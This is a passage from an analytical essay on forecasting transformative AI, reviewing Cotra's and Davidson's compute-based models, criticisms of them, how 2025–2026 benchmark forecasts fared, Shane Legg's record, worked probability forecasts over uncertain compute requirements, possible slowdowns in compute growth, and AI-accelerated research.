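Alexander argues that Cotra's method was basically sound and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current opinion. Simple arithmetic supports this. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below her median requirement of 10³⁵. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would close that gap in 21 years, by 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take 11 years, until 2031. Her published median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. To reach 2031 at 3.6-fold growth, she would have had to lower the requirement about 200,000-fold.

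Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, but Crox's own account is different. The model originally gave 2040 for AI that can automate the whole economy. Crox made two changes to it and reported the effect of each.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
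| Both | Late 2028 |

The measured growth rates alone brought the date forward by five or six years, and lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP brought it forward by about eight. The 2030 figure is an average over three scenarios, all with a lower requirement than Davidson's. Crox's result therefore depends at least as much on the lower requirement as on the growth rates, and only the growth rates were measured. Crox based the requirement on a judgement of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute.

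Crox tried other values for that gap. With a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude, a higher estimate of present automation and no slowdown in growth, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026. That won't happen, so at least one of those assumptions was too aggressive. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, less present automation and much slower growth, full automation would come around 2036.

The relation Davidson proposed between compute and automation has hardly been tested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%. Forecasters can't check this until AI has clearly passed 20%.

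Agreement between the corrected forecast and current opinion is weak evidence for either, because people who now expect AGI around 2030 have seen the same growth rates, and many have used models descended from Cotra's. If the true requirement is 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, the corrected forecast is about five years too early even if growth never slows, yet observations up to 2026 could be the same. Alexander acknowledges that Cotra's weighted average of anchors may have produced a sensible estimate by luck.

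### What became of the criticisms

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law would continue. So far, the price of compute has fallen faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander predicts that AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law fails, in which case the assumption won't have mattered much.

Nostalgebraist also pointed out in passing that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast turned out to be the weakest of the measurable inputs. Nostalgebraist gave the reliance on one paper as a reason to trust the dates less, but didn't use it to argue for earlier ones.

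Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed. He also thought the report was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If effective compute could grow anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year, an increase of 11.5 orders of magnitude would take between 11 and 29 years. The date could then be anywhere from 2031 to 2049, even if the required compute were known exactly. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median forecast in 2026. Hobbhahn's criticism that the report was overconfident has held up best, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

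Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did because he thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find a better one first. Opinion has moved toward earlier AGI, but not because somebody found such a method. Alexander considers the reasoning models of 2024 an important change, but not the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

Other critics argued for later dates. Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and gave five arguments for lengthening its median timelines, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them. Advances in compute and algorithms have since led most forecasters to shorten their timelines instead. But Davidson's date is still well in the future, so it is too early to say that Kannegieter was wrong.

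### Forecasts with a defined target

Forecasting a score on a particular test doesn't require guessing a threshold, so any error must come from the trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts, including his own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed forecasts from a survey about the end of 2025. The table gives results from both.

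| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025, survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025, survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025, survey median | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026, Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026, Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
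| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026, most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate, end of 2026, superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

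Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, but if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The difference matters on FrontierMath, where the odds of solving a problem rose roughly 23-fold between the end of 2025 and September 2026, from about 2:3 to about 16:1.

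The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey, however, was almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025. Todd's forecast for a year later was lower, so he could have avoided part of his error with information available at the time.

The largest forecasting error was about mathematical research. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of them the month before, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had underestimated the test scores, and he had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing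 new insights. The second error was about what a score implies, so a better trend line for FrontierMath wouldn't have fixed it.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

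Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The measurement of 12 hours doesn't contradict her median of 24, and it was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She reached her conclusion by adding ten more months of progress. With a doubling time of seven months, 12 hours becomes about 32, which is above her median but inside her range. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, it becomes about 60. She also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

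The trend had passed 16 hours, the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure, so even this well-defined forecast may never get an exact score.

Cotra also questions whether longer horizons mean much. Debugging one failing test is a one-hour task that several people can't usefully share, but a project that takes years is normally a collection of smaller tasks. If every long project could be fully split up this way, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The required horizon could therefore be as short as two weeks of work or as long as a year. If horizons double every four months, models would reach those two lengths about a year and a half apart, and the speed at which they passed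 12 hours doesn't show which length is required.

### Shane Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has one of the longest records of any forecaster. In December 2009, he plotted 50 years of supercomputer speeds and predicted about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 (Legg, 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*). This was a very good ten-year forecast, since the fastest machine in 2020 reached about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and another passed 10¹⁸ in 2022.

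Legg thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. These dates depended less on compute than the graph suggests. He wrote that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. He guessed that advances in machine learning would produce a good enough substitute for the brain's cortex within about ten years, and he expected little help from neuroscientists who study the cortex. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90% confident when other experts, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, strongly disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had similar estimates, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample.

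His more recent forecasts use a different milestone. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years later. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, in September 2026 he was still comfortable with the 50% figure and thought it premature to say AGI had arrived. On 25 November he gave a provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028.

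Legg's 2009 forecast still looks very good if it was about minimal AGI. If it was about full AGI, he now expects that in the early 2030s, several years after his old mean but within his old range. Either way, 2025 passed without AGI by his standard. His record is good evidence that supercomputer speeds were predictable, and some evidence for his judgement about algorithms. It doesn't support any particular compute requirement, because his dates didn't depend on one.

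### When ability arrives but its effects don't

Forecasts about the consequences of AI have often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He now calls the prediction "way early" in an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, but cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. Hinton had also based his view of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients.

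So Hinton was roughly right that AI would learn to read scans and wrong about what would follow. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026) makes the same distinction for the whole economy, arguing that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right and that this makes the lack of visible disruption more puzzling. But Todd and most other forecasters had expected little effect on GDP or employment by 2026. Because transformative AI requires the world to change, a record of underestimating test scores is a poor reason to move its date earlier by the same amount.

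### What late forecasts imply about the requirement

Faster growth in effective compute means that developers reach any fixed requirement sooner, but also that they have already tried far more compute without building transformative AI. If effective compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level in 2020, it would have reached about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, in 2020 terms. At 10.7-fold a year, it reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 700 times as much.

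Under the log-uniform distribution from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP used earlier, for example, the median requirement is about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP if 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP has not been enough for transformative AI. If 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP has not been enough, the median is about 7 × 10³². A forecaster who corrects the trend should therefore raise the requirement as well. The forecast date is still earlier, because the median is about three years away at the faster rate, compared with about eight at the slower one. The requirement rises less for a forecaster who already had good reasons to rule out low values.

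The late forecasts are also not independent. Many people underestimated mathematics scores, time horizons and revenue in the same period, partly because they all doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last. Their errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to dozens of separate lessons about how forecasters think.

Many forecasters have since corrected for predicting dates that were too late. Todd says he had done so by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures forecasters moved to 2027 after seeing acceleration at Anthropic that was very unlikely under their own model. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of that change but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, because past observations are noisy and small differences in acceleration can change the forecast date by a lot. Subtracting a few more years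 from one of these updated forecasts because forecasts are usually too late would correct the same error twice.

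## Forecasts that hold over a range of thresholds

A forecaster who doesn't know the requirement, R, can still make useful claims about dates, because some claims need much less information about R than others. The table gives an example of each kind of claim from a forecast worked through below.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the forecaster must assume about R |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If R is six orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, developers will reach it in about 11 years | Nothing, since R is an input |
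| Interval | Developers will reach R in 1 to 31 years | A lower and an upper end |
| Probabilistic | There is a 27% chance that they reach R within four years | A probability for every part of the range |
| Comparative | They are more likely to reach R in a given year before growth slows than in a given year afterwards | A fairly even spread of probability over the range |

Karnofsky used the biological anchors to give a range of dates with approximate ends. Shulman compared periods, arguing that AGI is more likely during a rapid build-up of compute. All these claims are about when developers will have enough effective compute. They give a date for the technology itself only if somebody builds it soon after that.

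### A worked forecast

Suppose that R lies between 1 and 12 orders of magnitude above the effective compute of today's largest training runs. Effective compute grows by 1 order a year for four years and by 0.3 orders a year after that. Total growth after t years, in orders of magnitude, is then

G(t) = t for the first 4 years

G(t) = 4 + 0.3 × (t − 4) after that

These numbers are illustrative, but each has some basis. One order a year is about the recent pace, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a similar path, with 1,000-fold growth by the end of the decade if there are no major obstacles. The slower rate is roughly what would remain if budgets stopped growing, with cheaper chips still adding 0.17 orders a year. Algorithms now add about 0.5 if they improve 3-fold a year, but only about 0.12 if their progress slowed in the same proportion as compute. The largest known run was worth at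 least about 10²⁹ FLOP in Cotra's units, so the upper end of 12 orders is close to the evolution anchor.

Developers reach the lower end of the range after one year and the upper end after about 31 years (4 + 8/0.3). If R has a log-uniform distribution, the chance that they have reached R by year t is (G(t) − 1)/11. After four years the chance is 3/11, or 27%. After ten years G is 5.8, so the chance is 4.8/11, or 44%.

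The next table repeats the calculation with other upper ends. An upper end of six orders of magnitude is near Cotra's median requirement, and one of 20 is beyond even the evolution anchor with the full correction for luck.

| R, in orders above today | Earliest and latest date | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Between 10 and 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 to 11 years | 60% | 96% | 4% |
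| 1 to 12 | 1 to 31 years | 27% | 44% | 27% |
| 1 to 20 | 1 to 57 years | 16% | 25% | 16% |

The upper end changes the figures people usually want from a forecast. It moves the median from 3.5 years to 12 or 26, and arrival within ten years from almost certain to fairly unlikely. But some conclusions are the same in every row. A fast year gets about 3.3 times as much probability as a slow one, as long as R could lie in the orders of magnitude covered. Arrival is more likely in the next ten years than in the ten years after them, and the four years to the end of 2030 get at least as much probability as the decade that follows.

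These comparisons depend instead on the lower end of the range. If R is between 3 and 12 orders of magnitude above today's compute, the chance is 11% within four years, 31% within ten, and 33% in the ten years after that, so the second decade is slightly more likely than the first. Evidence about how close today's systems are to the goal therefore matters most for comparing decades, while evidence about brains and evolution matters most for estimating the latest plausible date.

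### When fast growth makes a year more likely

The chance that developers reach R in a particular year is the probability that R lies in the range of compute they pass through that year. If the probability distribution for R is flat across orders of magnitude, passing through twice as many orders of magnitude in a year doubles the chance, which supports Shulman's argument. The argument fails if R is high and the forecaster knows it to within a narrow range.

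Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that R is nine orders of magnitude above today's level, with a normal distribution around that guess. The growth path is the same as before.

| Distribution of R | Chance in year 4, the last fast year | Chance in the most likely slow year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of 1 order | Almost zero | 12% |
| Normal, 2 orders | 0.5% | 6% |
| Normal, 4 orders | 4% | 3% |
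| Log-uniform from 1 to 12 orders | 9% | 3% |

With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, about two-thirds of the probability falls between years 17 and 24, when growth is slow. The fast-growth years become more likely again once the standard deviation reaches somewhere between three and four orders. Cotra's distribution was probably that wide. A forecaster who thinks R is high needs a better argument than hers to say that the build-up years don't matter.

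Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give an example of a requirement that is high but very uncertain. They estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They thought that the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by no more than two orders in 15 years. They still gave AGI a 16% chance of costing less than $25 an hour to run, although these figures seem to rule out AI at human cost by 2043. They were only 80% confident that AGI's compute requirement would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction.

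A normal curve with that spread gives a 17% chance that AGI needs at least three orders of magnitude less compute than their central estimate, which is close to their result. If they had been 80% confident that their estimate was right to within one order of magnitude, that chance would have been less than 0.01%. A high estimate of R makes early arrival very unlikely only if the forecaster has good reason to be confident in the estimate.

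The difference between fast and slow years is also smaller if progress depends partly on the passage of time, as in Davidson's calendar-year trials. Suppose a forecaster gives half the weight to the log-uniform forecast from 1 to 12 orders of magnitude and half to a model with a 3% chance of transformative AI every year. Transformative AI is then about twice as likely to arrive in a fast year as in a slow one, instead of 3.3 times as likely.

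### How soon growth might slow

The worked forecast assumes that effective compute will keep growing tenfold a year for four years. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, spending has to rise about 2.2-fold a year, or 25-fold over the four years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The company would have to spend about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2030.

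In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that expansion on this scale would take longer than the trend suggests. Investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see the results of one expansion before they pay for another ten times larger. Larger expansions also take longer to complete. A company can rent a small cluster almost at once and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

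A year later the leading companies had not slowed down. According to Epoch AI, by November 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. The computing capacity of the largest data centre had been doubling every seven months. Companies can also build faster than the usual lead times. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

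However, these companies can't increase their compute faster than the rest of the industry for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total recently grew 2.6-fold a year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). If all three companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the three would be using all of the world's AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

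Training runs will also stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that their duration has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. The 5-fold figure is an average since 2020, and a speaker on an Epoch AI podcast thought the current rate was probably already lower.

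Chip sales are already growing much more slowly than in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that these could be temporary because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep growing at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, pretraining compute would take until about 2050 to grow again by the same factor as this decade. The leading companies' revenue has grown quickly enough to make an early end to funding less likely, but it would have to keep growing to pay for the larger clusters.

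### What a slowdown would do to AI's abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower compute growth would delay longer time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and improvements get harder to find over time. If training and experimental compute grow together, then in the long run

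growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The ratio λ/β is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. The whole multiplier is treated as a constant because compute and the horizon both grew steadily in the past. If compute growth halves, growth in the horizon also halves, because developers train smaller models and run fewer experiments than they otherwise would.

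They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer, though the trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, this slowdown delays a 50% horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% horizon of one month by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delay to a one-week 50% horizon grows from two years to seven.

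The evidence that compute causes these gains is limited. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates have growth rates in a fixed ratio, even if neither affects the other. The model treats compute as the cause because it assumes that the supply of experiments limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the model leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, and its authors say that it stops applying if such systems start a self-sustaining acceleration.

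Strict proportionality also fits recent data badly. The horizon's estimated doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, and growth in training compute hasn't sped up to match. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Slower compute growth could still slow the horizon's current, faster growth, but the 2025 model is a poor guide to how much.

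### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI improves the algorithms used to train its successors, effective compute can grow faster than spending on chips and researchers would suggest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even without any growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three numbers:

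- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained for each proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5 (or 15 points for a tenfold increase)

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual increase from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a 4-fold speed-up. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, which gives an increase of 9% per point. They think 4-fold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

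A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6%, which leads to another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. If the true speed-up was 2-fold instead of 4-fold, the total is 1.4%. These totals assume the three numbers stay constant, which they probably won't.

The next table shows how different growth paths change the forecast for R between 1 and 12 orders above today.

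| Growth of effective compute | Earliest and latest date | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 1 to 31 years | 27% | 44% |
| Growth slows after two years instead of four | 1 to 35 years | 15% | 31% |
| Budgets stop growing after four years, but algorithms keep their pace | 1 to 16 years | 27% | 63% |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress for four years | 8 months to 24 years | 45% | 62% |
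| AI research exactly makes up for the later slowdown | 1 to 12 years | 27% | 82% |

AI that helps with research moves both ends of the interval earlier, and it can shorten the long slow period by more than a decade. A self-sustaining acceleration would move the latest date earlier still. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. By contrast, when METR asked in August 2025 about a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029, the median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

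Compute could still limit the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if developers have enough training compute to use it. AI's abilities then stop rising until compute catches up, no matter how many improvements it finds. Gundlach found gains that depend on scale, which suggests that this case is partly realistic. There may also be fewer improvements to find, because AI agents have tended to reach diminishing returns quickly when they optimise algorithms on their own. But there will be far more of these agents. According to Li, the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

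### From capability to effects

An effect that depends on a capability can't come before it, so a lower limit on the capability's date is also a lower limit on the date of its effects. The same isn't true of an upper limit, because people may take years to put the technology to use. In the original worked forecast, a five-year delay reduces the chance of large effects within ten years from 44% to 30%. A ten-year delay reduces it to zero and moves the 44% to the years from 10 to 20, which makes large effects more likely to begin in the second decade than in the first, reversing the original comparison.

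Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect delays like these. They think AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulation or better regulation could make testing faster. They also point out that people have resisted self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

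People who expect automated AI research reply that a sufficiently capable AI would remove many of the obstacles itself. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies, some of whom have predicted a century of progress within a few years. A narrower version is more convincing. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI can speed up its own development without first changing the rest of the economy. An AI company can use a better training algorithm without a clinical trial. If so, hospitals and regulators would have little influence over when very capable AI arrives, however much they delay its use in medicine.

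But in the same model, AI could improve rapidly at AI research and much less at other economically valuable work. This could happen if AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Society can also slow AI research. For example, local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

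Kapoor and colleagues take automated research seriously but doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended part of it. They had frontier agents write AI research papers, and expert reviewers rejected every paper. That result is evidence about 2026 systems, and their argument about institutions doesn't depend on it. *From AGI to ASI* says that even systems far beyond human level would not necessarily be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. Progress in a field can also require more and more research effort, which would offset part of what AI adds.

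Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate probabilities for the steps between capability and effect. Their first three, for suitable algorithms, fast learning and affordable running costs, multiply to a 3.8% chance by 2043. Seven more conditions, including cheap robots, enough chips and power, and no derailment by regulation or war, reduce this to 0.4%. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. Their figures for algorithms and learning also look too low after the progress since 2023, but the later conditions would still apply if those figures were corrected.

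In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15%, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Moll and Imas therefore don't expect transformative AI by Cotra's definition, which requires roughly tenfold faster economic growth, before the late 2030s at the earliest, however soon developers reach R.
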